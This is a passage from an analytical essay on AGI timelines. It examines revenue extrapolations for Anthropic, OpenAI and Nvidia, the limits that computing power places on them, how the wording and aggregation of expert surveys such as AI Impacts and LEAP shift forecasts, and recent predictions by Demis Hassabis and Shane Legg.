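Larsen's definition also fits poorly with such a high limit, because an AI that matters more to AI research than people do could exist inside one company long before AI earned a tenth of the world's income.

Larsen gets a window of only two years, even though the limits are a factor of 100 apart, because revenue that grows tenfold a year increases 100-fold in that time. If revenue doubled every year instead, the same increase would take more than six and a half years.

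### Erdil's and Greenblatt's calculations

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil (2025), then a researcher at Epoch AI, derived his threshold for the full automation of remote work from wages. About 60% of US output goes to labour, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or $7.4 trillion a year. The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because fewer jobs elsewhere can be done remotely.

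Erdil then extrapolated the revenue of Nvidia, which publishes quarterly accounts and sells chips to most of the industry. If its growth didn't slow, its revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years, around 2032 or 2033. But he expected growth to slow. He gave full automation of remote work about a 30% chance within ten years, and his median estimate for it was about 20 years, around 2045.

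Nvidia has since kept up with the faster of these paths. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier and equivalent to $463 billion a year. If annualised revenue kept growing by 103% a year, it would reach $20 trillion in 5.3 years, early in 2032. Erdil expected a slowdown partly because Nvidia's growth since early 2023 had looked linear, with annualised revenue rising by about $20 billion each quarter. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) gives revenue of $57 billion for the same quarter of 2025, so annualised revenue rose by an average of $59 billion a quarter over the following year.

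Erdil's threshold could be wrong in either direction. If AI did remote work for a tenth of what people charge, the whole industry might earn only about $2 trillion from automating all of it, and Nvidia at its current growth would reach $2 trillion about three years before $20 trillion. But Nvidia receives only part of what customers pay for AI, so its revenue might never reach $20 trillion even if AI did all the world's remote work.

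Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research answered Erdil in 2025 with a calculation based on AI developers' revenue. His milestone was AI making up about 20% of the US economy, or $6 trillion a year, which he thought would come at around the same time as the automation of remote work. He worked it out as follows:

- AI companies would earn about $20 billion in 2025, half of it in the United States, and their revenue had been tripling every year.
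- Customers might get ten times as much value from AI as they paid for it, so $6 trillion of value would require about $600 billion of US revenue.
- Growing from $10 billion to $600 billion takes 3.7 years if revenue triples every year, which leads to the first half of 2029.

Greenblatt thought growth would probably slow, and he gave about a 35% chance that revenue would keep growing at least this fast until it reached $600 billion before 2030. He also thought customers might get value worth only three or five times what they paid. A multiplier of three would raise the required revenue to $2 trillion and add about a year.

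His starting figure of $20 billion a year in mid-2025 was close. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that OpenAI earned nearly $3 in 2025 for every dollar Anthropic earned, which puts the two companies' combined revenue for that year at about $18 billion. Revenue has since grown faster than he assumed. Tripling every year would have brought it to an annual rate of about $79 billion by the end of September 2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI alone had reached about $121 billion.

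Much also depends on whose revenue a forecaster extrapolates. Each year, Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold, the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI has grown about 4.5-fold, and Nvidia's has doubled. Anthropic grew faster than the industry partly because it overtook OpenAI, and it can't keep gaining market share once it has most of the market. If the two companies' combined revenue kept growing 4.5-fold a year, it would reach $10 trillion in September 2029, nine months later than Anthropic's alone would on Larsen's trend.

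### How much a slowdown would delay the date

If revenue R multiplies by g every year, it reaches a threshold T after

years = log(T / R) / log(g)

Anthropic's revenue would have to grow 123-fold to go from October's $81 billion to $10 trillion. At tenfold growth a year, that would take log 123 / log 10 = 2.1 years, until December 2028. The same calculation from July's $65 billion gives October 2028, two months earlier, because revenue grew more slowly than tenfold a year between July and October.

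Erdil thought it most plausible that the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. Each doubling then takes 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as long as the one before. If growth starts at tenfold a year, the first doubling takes less than four months and the seventh two and a half years.

| Growth of Anthropic's run rate from $81 billion | Years to $10 trillion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10x a year | 2.1 | December 2028 |
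| 3x a year | 4.4 | March 2031 |
| 2x a year | 6.9 | October 2033 |
| Starts at 10x, rate falls 30% with each doubling | 7.7 | July 2034 |
| Starts at 3x, rate falls 30% with each doubling | 16.1 | December 2042 |

Since May, Anthropic's run rate has grown at about 3.3x a year, so the rows that start at 3x are closer to its recent pace than those that start at 10x. If growth falls as Erdil expects, the projected date is nearly twelve years later than if growth holds steady. Applying Erdil's rule from Nvidia's latest quarter gives a date of about 2040 for $20 trillion.

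There are good precedents for a slowdown. According to Erdil, the combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Over the next 25 years, it doubled at most twice more after inflation. In the discussion of Schubert's *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), the commenter JoshYou quotes a projection, based on investor data, that fast-growing software companies lose between a third and a half of their growth rate each time their revenue doubles beyond $50 million.

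Anthropic hasn't followed this pattern. At the start of 2025, it had $1 billion of revenue and tenfold growth. Under Erdil's rule, it would have reached $81 billion in early 2031, but it got there in 22 months. Greenblatt's explanation is that most companies slow down when they run out of new customers for roughly the same product, while AI companies keep releasing better products. If he is right, revenue will keep growing quickly for as long as each new model can do valuable work that the last one couldn't.

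A single year's growth can still be misleading. Moderna's revenue grew two and a half times in one quarter of 2021, from a run rate of about $7 billion, but this growth soon collapsed because it had been driven by the pandemic. Anthropic has had no comparable one-off event, but much of its revenue depends on usage, which customers can cut at short notice. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply. PYMNTS reports a revenue target of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. On Larsen's trend, Anthropic's revenue that year would be about $3.9 trillion, twenty times the target.

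### Limits on computing power

Anthropic can't sell more answers than its chips can produce. In 2025 Erdil estimated that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100 (then a standard Nvidia chip for AI) or equivalent. He found that this figure had stayed fairly constant since ChatGPT came out, although the models had become far more capable. Revenue had grown because companies were running more chips.

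A larger supply of chips can't fully explain Anthropic's growth in 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier, and its supply of chips almost certainly didn't grow that much. It must also have earned more from each chip, for example by charging more or by moving chips from research to serving customers. But moving chips can add only a limited amount of revenue, because each chip can be moved only once.

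Suppose Anthropic's computing power triples every year, the rate assumed for 2027 in one of the replies to Larsen. In the time revenue took to grow from $81 billion to $10 trillion on Larsen's trend, computing power would grow about tenfold, so revenue per unit of computing power would have to rise about twelvefold.

Recent figures show no sign of such an increase. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* adds that this ratio fell from the previous quarter, partly because Anthropic bought an extra $5 billion of computing power under short-term contracts. At $1.70 per dollar, revenue of $10 trillion a year would require spending nearly $6 trillion a year on computing.

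The Standard also gives Anthropic's future commitments, mostly for computing. About $447.5 billion falls before the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. At $1.70 of revenue per dollar spent, that would bring in about $179 billion a year, close to the target for 2028. Anthropic's current contracts are therefore enough for a company about twice its present size, though it can sign more, and better models may earn more per dollar.

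Anthropic could escape this limit if its models did much more valuable work with the same chips. A law firm might pay a hundred times more for an AI that could run a case than for one that summarises documents, even if both used similar computing power. But capability would have to improve first, and revenue would follow.

### Is the argument circular?

Larsen chose $10 trillion as his upper limit because he thinks a company could hardly earn that much without general AI. If so, Anthropic can reach $10 trillion by the end of 2028 only if general AI arrives first, and the chance that the trend lasts that long can't be higher than the chance of general AI by then. Someone who gives general AI by the end of 2028 a 10% chance has to give the trend at most a 10% chance of lasting until then, so showing them where the trend leads gives them no reason to change their estimate.

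Larsen's defenders reply that the argument uses revenue to measure how fast AI is improving. AI could in principle do everything that people do in the economy, so its revenue has no obvious limit, unlike a razor company's.

That reply gives a reason the trend *could* continue, but it doesn't make continued growth likely. Past growth is better evidence because explaining it doesn't require assuming general AI. Suppose someone thinks a year like Anthropic's 2026 is twice as likely if general AI will arrive before the end of 2030 as if it won't. Seeing such a year would then raise their probability of general AI by that date from 20% to 33%. Whether a ratio of two is reasonable depends on how often AI well short of general AI would earn this much.

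### Narrow products and the burden of proof

The philosopher Stefan Schubert argues that AI revenue growth has shifted the burden of proof to people who expect that growth to slow. Ten years ago, people who expected human-level AI within decades relied on intuition and long chains of argument, and a cautious person could reasonably dismiss them. Now a simple extrapolation of revenue implies that AI will become a large share of the economy within the next decade, and very long timelines require growth to slow dramatically. Schubert also responds to the objection that the figures are hype. He argues that investors may be wrong about what AI companies will be worth, but people who use AI every day are much less likely to be wrong about whether it is useful to them.

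Yarrow Bouchard, who replied to Schubert's essay, thinks the same revenue could come from an investment bubble or from narrow AI that is useful but won't lead to general AI soon. She objects to extrapolating any trend without an account of what causes it. Nobody expects a car to keep accelerating at the same rate until it exceeds the speed of light, because we know what will stop it. She points out that investors can't predict a share price by extending its chart and need an explanation of why it should rise.

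The comparison with share prices is weak. A share price already includes what investors expect, so its past rises are little help in predicting future ones. Revenue is more predictable, since most customers who pay for AI in October will pay again in November. Bouchard is right to ask for a cause, but anyone who expects growth to stop also needs to say what will stop it. Limited computing power is a better answer than the fact that most trends end.

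Schubert's claim is also much weaker than Larsen's. Anthropic would need to grow about 62% a year to go from $81 billion to $10 trillion in ten years. It grew slightly faster than that even in August and September, the slowest stretch in the table of run rates. Larsen's trend requires growth of 900% a year for two years. A reader can accept that Schubert has shifted the burden of proof on whether AI will become a large part of the economy by the late 2030s and still think Larsen's date very unlikely.

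The possibility of a bubble affects Erdil's calculation more than Larsen's. Nvidia's customers buy chips because they expect demand for AI, so its sales could fall steeply if they have bought too many. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for work its models already do. Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and some of that money may return to Nvidia as chip orders.

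Bouchard's point about narrow AI is harder to answer. Another commenter on Schubert's essay, Craig Green, thinks present-day AI could already add a great deal to the economy if there were enough chips to run it and companies had time to reorganise their work. Surveys of workers support his view. AI assists in 6.3% of American working hours. If that rose to 63% and customers paid the same for each hour, revenue would grow tenfold without any improvement in the models. Anthropic's revenue would exceed $800 billion a year.

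Defenders of Larsen's argument have narrowed it in response. They accept that models not much better than today's might earn $10 trillion after spreading through the economy for another decade. But if a company earned that much by 2029, they think its product would have to be able to replace a professional directly, because no one would have had time to build specialised products for every industry. On this version, forecasters have to consider how quickly revenue arrives as well as the amount. A run rate of $1 trillion at the end of 2027 would be strong evidence that general AI was close, much stronger than the same run rate in 2035.

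Adoption can lag years behind capability, so general AI could also arrive while its developer's revenue is still a few hundred billion dollars. A forecaster who expects it only when revenue reaches $10 trillion would then give a date that is too late.

### Tying revenue to capability

The AI Futures Project has a partial answer to Bouchard's demand for a cause. In its August 2026 update it made the leading AI developer's revenue depend on capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), instead of on time. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index:

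revenue = R0 × 10^((ECI − ECI0) / 15)

R0 and ECI0 are today's revenue and today's score. The Project puts the current pace at about 15 points a year, which gives tenfold growth. If companies built data centres more slowly and the index rose by only 8 points a year, revenue would grow about 3.4-fold. If AI sped up research and the index rose by 25 points, revenue would grow 46-fold. (Erdil doubts that research will speed itself up like this before AI has automated much of the economy.)

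To predict when the automated coder will arrive, the Project's members guess what the leading company's revenue will be at that point. They work out which ECI score corresponds to that revenue, then use their model of computing power and software progress to estimate when AI will reach that score. Because they expect revenue growth to slow soon, they use a current growth rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold. At that rate, if ECI scores rise 15 points a year, revenue grows tenfold for every 18 to 21 points.

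The formula works fairly well over most of a year but badly over a few months. At a steady 15 points a year, the index would have risen 12.5 points in the first ten months of 2026, enough for revenue to grow 6.8-fold, and Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold. But from January to the middle of May, the formula predicts 2.4-fold growth, and the run rate grew 5.2-fold. In August and September, it predicts 47% growth, and the run rate grew 9%. If capability improves at a steady pace, it can't explain swings that large. The formula leaves out two other things that the Project says affect revenue: the share of computing power a company uses to serve customers and the profit it makes on each sale.

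Its members give more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers than to revenue, because they find it easier to estimate how much the automated coder would speed up programmers than how much revenue it would bring in. Kokotajlo is nevertheless struck that revenue, programmers' speed-up and the length of task that AI can complete all lead to about the same date, and this has made him somewhat more confident. But all three methods use the same model of computing power and software progress, so if that model is too optimistic, all three dates will be too early.

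## What do surveys of researchers and forecasters say, and how much depends on the wording?

To predict from revenue when general AI will arrive, a forecaster has to guess how much it would earn. Surveys avoid that guess by asking people when they expect general AI. But a small change in the question can move the combined answer by decades, and the method of combining the answers also affects the result.

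### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, it tried to reach everyone who had published in the previous year at six leading venues, including the conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and found email addresses for 20,066 people. In a pilot, it offered payment to about a thousand researchers and nothing to another thousand, and after comparing the response rates, it offered everyone $50. In total, 2,778 people answered, or 15% of those with working addresses.

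AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, has the newest results, but the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, or 10%. AI Impacts kept 1,580 of these after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake.

The table gives the years by which the combined forecast reaches 50%. The dates in the first three rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, and those in the last row from Portfolio.

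| Survey | Respondents | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task barely moved in six years, then came forward by 13 years in about 14 months. ChatGPT came out during those 14 months, and researchers were probably reacting to it like everyone else, so it would be a mistake to count its success and the shift in expert opinion as independent pieces of evidence.

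Sarma and colleagues mention an older finding that forecasters tend to place general AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they are asked. The AI Impacts series doesn't fit this pattern well, because the predicted wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Still, the 2024 survey's date of 2042 isn't unusually early by historical standards. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent expected the odds to reach 50% around 2040 to 2050. That survey's milestone was easier, since it required machines to do only most professions, and only as well as a typical person.

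The respondents who gave 2042 answered before the progress of 2025 and 2026. Researchers changed their forecast by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so they may have changed it a lot since December 2024.

Low response rates are a common objection to these surveys. In the discussion of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter called lilly argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI's risks may have ignored the invitation and would have answered differently. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered a question reached the end. AI Impacts also looked up non-respondents and found, among other differences, that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond. These researchers expect machines to outdo people sooner, so a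 representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

Employees of the leading AI companies are probably also under-represented, because these companies publish less than they used to at the venues AI Impacts draws on. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive progress than company researchers. More answers from the companies would therefore probably have made the forecast date earlier, though not necessarily more accurate.

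### Every task or every occupation

Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation as well. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date forecast for tasks, but in all four surveys it is more than 50 years later. In 2023, respondents who were asked about tasks gave a combined 50% chance that machines could do them all by 2047. Those who were asked about occupations gave between 10% and 20% by the same year.

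AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the 1,714 people who answered about tasks and the 774 who answered about occupations should have held similar opinions. With groups that large, chance can't explain a gap of 69 years, so the difference between the questions must have caused it.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ, but they point out that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that the question about occupations came after several others. Respondents first had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated and estimate when that would happen. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than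 someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

If that is the explanation, the later date may be the more carefully considered one. But a third question supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their field had covered since they started working in it. Extending each answer at a constant pace gives a median of 19 years, or about 2042. That calculation ignores acceleration, although 60% of respondents thought their field had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it.

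Adamczewski found that people report the date for tasks (2047) far more often than the date for occupations (2116). Readers who have seen only one date will think AI researchers expect full automation within a working lifetime if it is 2047, or after everyone now working has died if it is 2116.

### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

AI Impacts also varied how people gave their answers. It asked half of them how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half how likely the milestone was within certain numbers of years (10, 20 and 40 for the question about tasks). The median answers in 2023 were inconsistent between the two forms, even though someone who thinks a milestone is 50% likely within 20 years should give matching answers to both.

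| Question about machines that can do every task | Median answer |
|---|---|
| In how many years will it be 50% likely? | 20 years |
| How likely is it within 20 years? | 30% |
| How likely is it within 40 years? | 50% |

In the combined forecasts, the chance of reaching this milestone hit 50% after 17 years (2040) among people who named years, and after 34 years (2057) among people who named probabilities. The same group of researchers could therefore be reported as expecting it by either date. The effect also appeared in 2016 and 2022, when people who named years again gave earlier forecasts.

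One likely reason is that the question about years assumes the milestone will arrive. People who doubt that it will have no obvious way to answer, whereas those asked for probabilities can write 0%. Some respondents seem to have got round this by entering enormous numbers. When asked how many years it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation, respondents gave a mean answer of about 784,000, although the median was 70.

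Wording can matter much more when the probabilities are small. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk of a catastrophe from AI. The typical estimate fell by a factor of several hundred thousand when the question gave the odds of other rare events as examples. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be swayed less, but the factor of two in their own dates suggests that wording affects them too. Anyone making a personal forecast can check for this effect by answering both forms of the question and comparing the answers.

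### Turning thousands of answers into one date

Each respondent gives only three points, and half of them give years while the other half give probabilities. To combine them all, AI Impacts first turns each person's answers into a full curve that gives the probability F(t) that the milestone arrives within t years. It uses the gamma distribution:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

The constant k sets the curve's shape, θ stretches it in time, and Γ(k) scales it so that it levels off at 1. AI Impacts chooses the k and θ that minimize the squared error between the curve and the respondent's three points. For example, the median answers for every task were a 10% chance after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 50. A curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 years fits these answers well, reaching those probabilities after about 5, 20 and 53 years.

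Gamma curves fit other answers badly, because a curve with two adjustable constants can't pass through every possible set of three points. Adamczewski describes a respondent who gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. He replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, but this made little difference to the combined forecast.

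The next step matters more. AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities for each year:

average F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

It publishes the year in which this average reaches 50%. Averaging the years people name would be useless, as the 784,000 shows. But an average of probabilities still gives a lot of weight to a minority with strong views. When respondents estimated the chance that machines could do every occupation within 50 years, the mean was 25% and the median only 10%, because a few people gave very high probabilities.

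In later years the effect reverses, and a minority who still think the milestone unlikely pull the mean down. The mean therefore reaches low probabilities in earlier years than the median does, and high probabilities in later years. For full automation of occupations by 2100, many fitted probabilities are close to zero and many are close to 100%, so a mean near the middle matches the opinion of very few respondents.

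Adamczewski took the median instead and combined the questions about tasks and occupations into one forecast. The table compares his results with the ones he got from AI Impacts' method. (His figure for occupations is 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

| Forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, AI Impacts' method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
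| Every occupation, AI Impacts' method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and he chose it partly for convenience, so it would be wrong to treat 2073 as a correction of 2047. He is much more confident that summaries should show how widely researchers disagree. A quarter of them gave automation by 2048 a probability below 1%, and another quarter gave it a probability above 60%.

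People can truthfully cite the same survey for a 20% chance by 2031, to support a fast timeline, or for an even chance by 2110, to dismiss one. Neither figure amounts to even odds by the end of 2030.

### LEAP's 2050

AI Impacts recruits a new sample for each survey, so part of any change between surveys could come from different people answering. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP surveys the same panel repeatedly, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Its experts include AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers.

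This design lets the Institute measure how individual people change their minds. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, it asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, average ratings rose modestly over nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06 for the experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for the superforecasters.

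Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. It then asked in what year this would happen, if it happened. The median expert gave 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance that it would happen before 2039 and a 25% chance that it would happen after 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

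Those years apply only if general AI arrives before 2100. Without that condition, even odds come in about 2057 instead of 2050, and every probability in the experts' forecast falls by a fifth:

| By the end of | If it arrives before 2100 | Without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The correction is larger when the panel thinks general AI is less likely to arrive this century. If the experts had kept the same conditional years, the headline would have been "2050" whatever chance they gave. But at a 55% chance, their unconditional median would be about 2087, and at any chance below 50%, they would have no median year before 2100.

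The definition also affects the date. LEAP defines general AI as a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional within a cost limit. A footnote in the Institute's own summary describes a more capable system, one that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work, and leaves out the cost limit. A reader who relied on the footnote would think the panel had forecast when that more capable system would arrive. The panelists were also asked when most of them will agree that general AI exists, so the date includes any time they spend disagreeing about whether it does.

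LEAP's experts gave a later date than the researchers in AI Impacts' newest survey, who expected machines to be able to do every task by 2042. This is surprising because LEAP leaves out physical work and asked its question 16 months later, after much further progress. The gap could partly reflect the different respondents and LEAP's requirement that a product be on sale. Wording may also explain some of it, since LEAP's definition refers to "every primarily non-physical occupation", and respondents in the AI Impacts surveys gave much later dates when the question mentioned occupations.

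The experts on the panel disagree widely. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems (a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from differences between people. If variation here means variance, pooling everyone's forecasts gives a distribution about 1.4 times (√2) as wide as a typical expert's. Someone who adopts the view of a single well-informed expert will therefore usually be too confident.

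### A share of votes reported as a probability

In its first wave, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The Institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

The experts estimated what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out that this is different from estimating how likely each scenario was. She compared it with an election forecast, where a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate is 90% likely to win.

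A predicted share sets only wide limits on the probability of a majority. If a forecaster's answer of 23% is the average share of panelists they expect to choose "rapid", they could think the probability that most will choose it is anywhere from zero to 46%. It is zero if they are certain that the share will be exactly 23%. At the other extreme, they might expect a bare majority to choose "rapid" with a probability of 46%, and nobody to choose it otherwise, which also averages 23%.

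One of LEAP's researchers defended asking about panelists' future opinions by saying that the Institute can check the answers in 2030 and reward accurate ones. That is a good reason, but the answers are still predicted shares of panelists, not probabilities. After Bouchard and another critic, who writes as titotal, objected, the Institute changed both its report and *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the post that announced the panel. Both now give 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

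The later question about general AI also depends on the panelists' future opinions, but it avoids this flaw by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

Bouchard also objected that people who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no option to choose. Even in that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and unload the dishwasher. The researcher replied that the question asked for the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. This answers the objection about the missing option, but the label "slow" may still have influenced people by suggesting that a reasonable person would expect at least this much progress.

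### Are current methods enough?

Some surveys ask what general AI will require instead of when it will arrive. In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. The question didn't mention a date, so the result doesn't show that most researchers expect general AI to take a long time, though people often cite it as evidence of that. A researcher who thinks a new idea is necessary may also think someone will have it soon.

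A small poll from October 2026 suggests that some researchers believe both that general AI already exists or will arrive within five years and that it requires a fundamental breakthrough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Just over 22% thought general AI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and a further 19% expected it in three to five years, for a total of 66%. Yet 52% thought it required a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% and 52% add up to 118%, at least 18% of respondents must have given both answers. Some of them presumably expect the breakthrough within five years. Others may think it has already happened, or may have been inconsistent.

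The Cybernews poll's median is around 2030, twenty years earlier than LEAP's. The poll is much too small to show that researchers in general now hold this view, and people with strong opinions may have been more willing to take part. Its definition was also easier to meet. Cybernews asked about a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, while LEAP's system has to beat most professionals in every non-physical occupation. If a fifth of respondents think a milestone has already been reached, forecasts of its arrival partly reflect how respondents define it.

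### What building AI teaches about forecasting it

People who build AI systems know things that outsiders don't, such as which results are fragile and which problems no one has managed to solve. This should help them most with forecasts of the next year or two. Whether general AI arrives in the 2040s depends at least as much on investment, chip supply and politics, and researchers learn little about those from training models.

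Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that specialists in other fields have often forecast poorly. They also take the effects of wording as evidence that the forecasts are inaccurate, since a group with a firm view of the future wouldn't shift it by decades because the wording changed. As Sarma and colleagues note, nobody has a track record of predicting general AI, so the best available check is to score easier predictions whose outcomes are already known.

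Only 7.6% of respondents to the 2023 survey said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. This makes it less likely that enthusiasts dominate the survey, but it also means that most of the dates came from people who considered the question for a few minutes. AI Impacts calls the results rough estimates and argues that they are still worth having because governments already base decisions on guesses about AI, usually without saying who made them.

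Superforecasters have shown skill at forecasting but mostly don't build AI, and their median differs from that of LEAP's experts by only three years. Knowing how AI works may therefore make little difference to a long-range forecast. But the agreement isn't strong evidence for either date, because both groups read much of the same news and research.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), economists forecast only modest growth even if AI progresses rapidly. Economists have good reason to know how slowly new technologies can affect output. But a growth forecast that assumes rapid AI progress doesn't estimate how likely that progress is, so it isn't evidence that general AI is far away.

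The surveys are more useful for tracking changes in opinion than for supplying a date. Both of AI Impacts' dates have moved earlier since 2022, by 18 years for tasks and 66 for occupations, so the direction of the change doesn't depend on which question is used. The size of the change is uncertain, because the gap between the two dates has varied from 56 to 104 years.

Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that general AI arrives before the end of 2030, and thinks that if it is far off, researchers surveyed in December 2024 had a 0.7 probability of naming a year as late as 2042. If general AI is near, they might well have named such a year anyway, since they had changed their minds only after ChatGPT made the progress obvious, so the reader puts that probability at 0.5. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71, and the researchers' late date lowers the reader's estimate from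 20% to about 15%.

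## How much weight do the predictions of AI company leaders deserve?

Most of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys had given little thought to when AI would overtake people. The leaders of AI companies think about it constantly and see new models before the public does, so they may know things that the surveys miss. But they also have to raise money and win over governments, and both are easier if people believe general AI is close.

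### What the leaders now predict

Hassabis changed his estimate several times in less than a year. Tom's Guide gives his figure from December 2025, Marcus (2026) quotes him from January and June in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, and Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) gives his estimate from May. The latest estimate is in a Wall Street Journal profile, which Mint also ran as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

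| Date | Hassabis's estimate for AGI | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | End of 2030 to end of 2035 |
| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 or 2030 |
| June 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The far end of his range moved six years earlier in ten months. The profile makes the change look smaller because it compares the October figure with an estimate of three to five years from earlier in 2026.

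Some of the change may come from a definition that is easier to meet. In January, Hassabis's definition required every human cognitive ability, including coming up with a new theory of physics as Einstein did. It also required an athlete's physical skill, which he thought robots were still far from having. The definition in the October profile covers only the cognitive range of the human brain.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He defines minimal AGI as AI that can do the cognitive tasks that most people can do, and full AGI as AI that can also match exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun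 safety controls, FT reports* says he was still "comfortable" with the 50% estimate in September 2026.

The two founders give similar dates, but what Hassabis means by AGI is much closer to what Legg calls full AGI. If minimal AGI came in 2028, then by Legg's figures full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034, at least a year later than Hassabis expects AGI.

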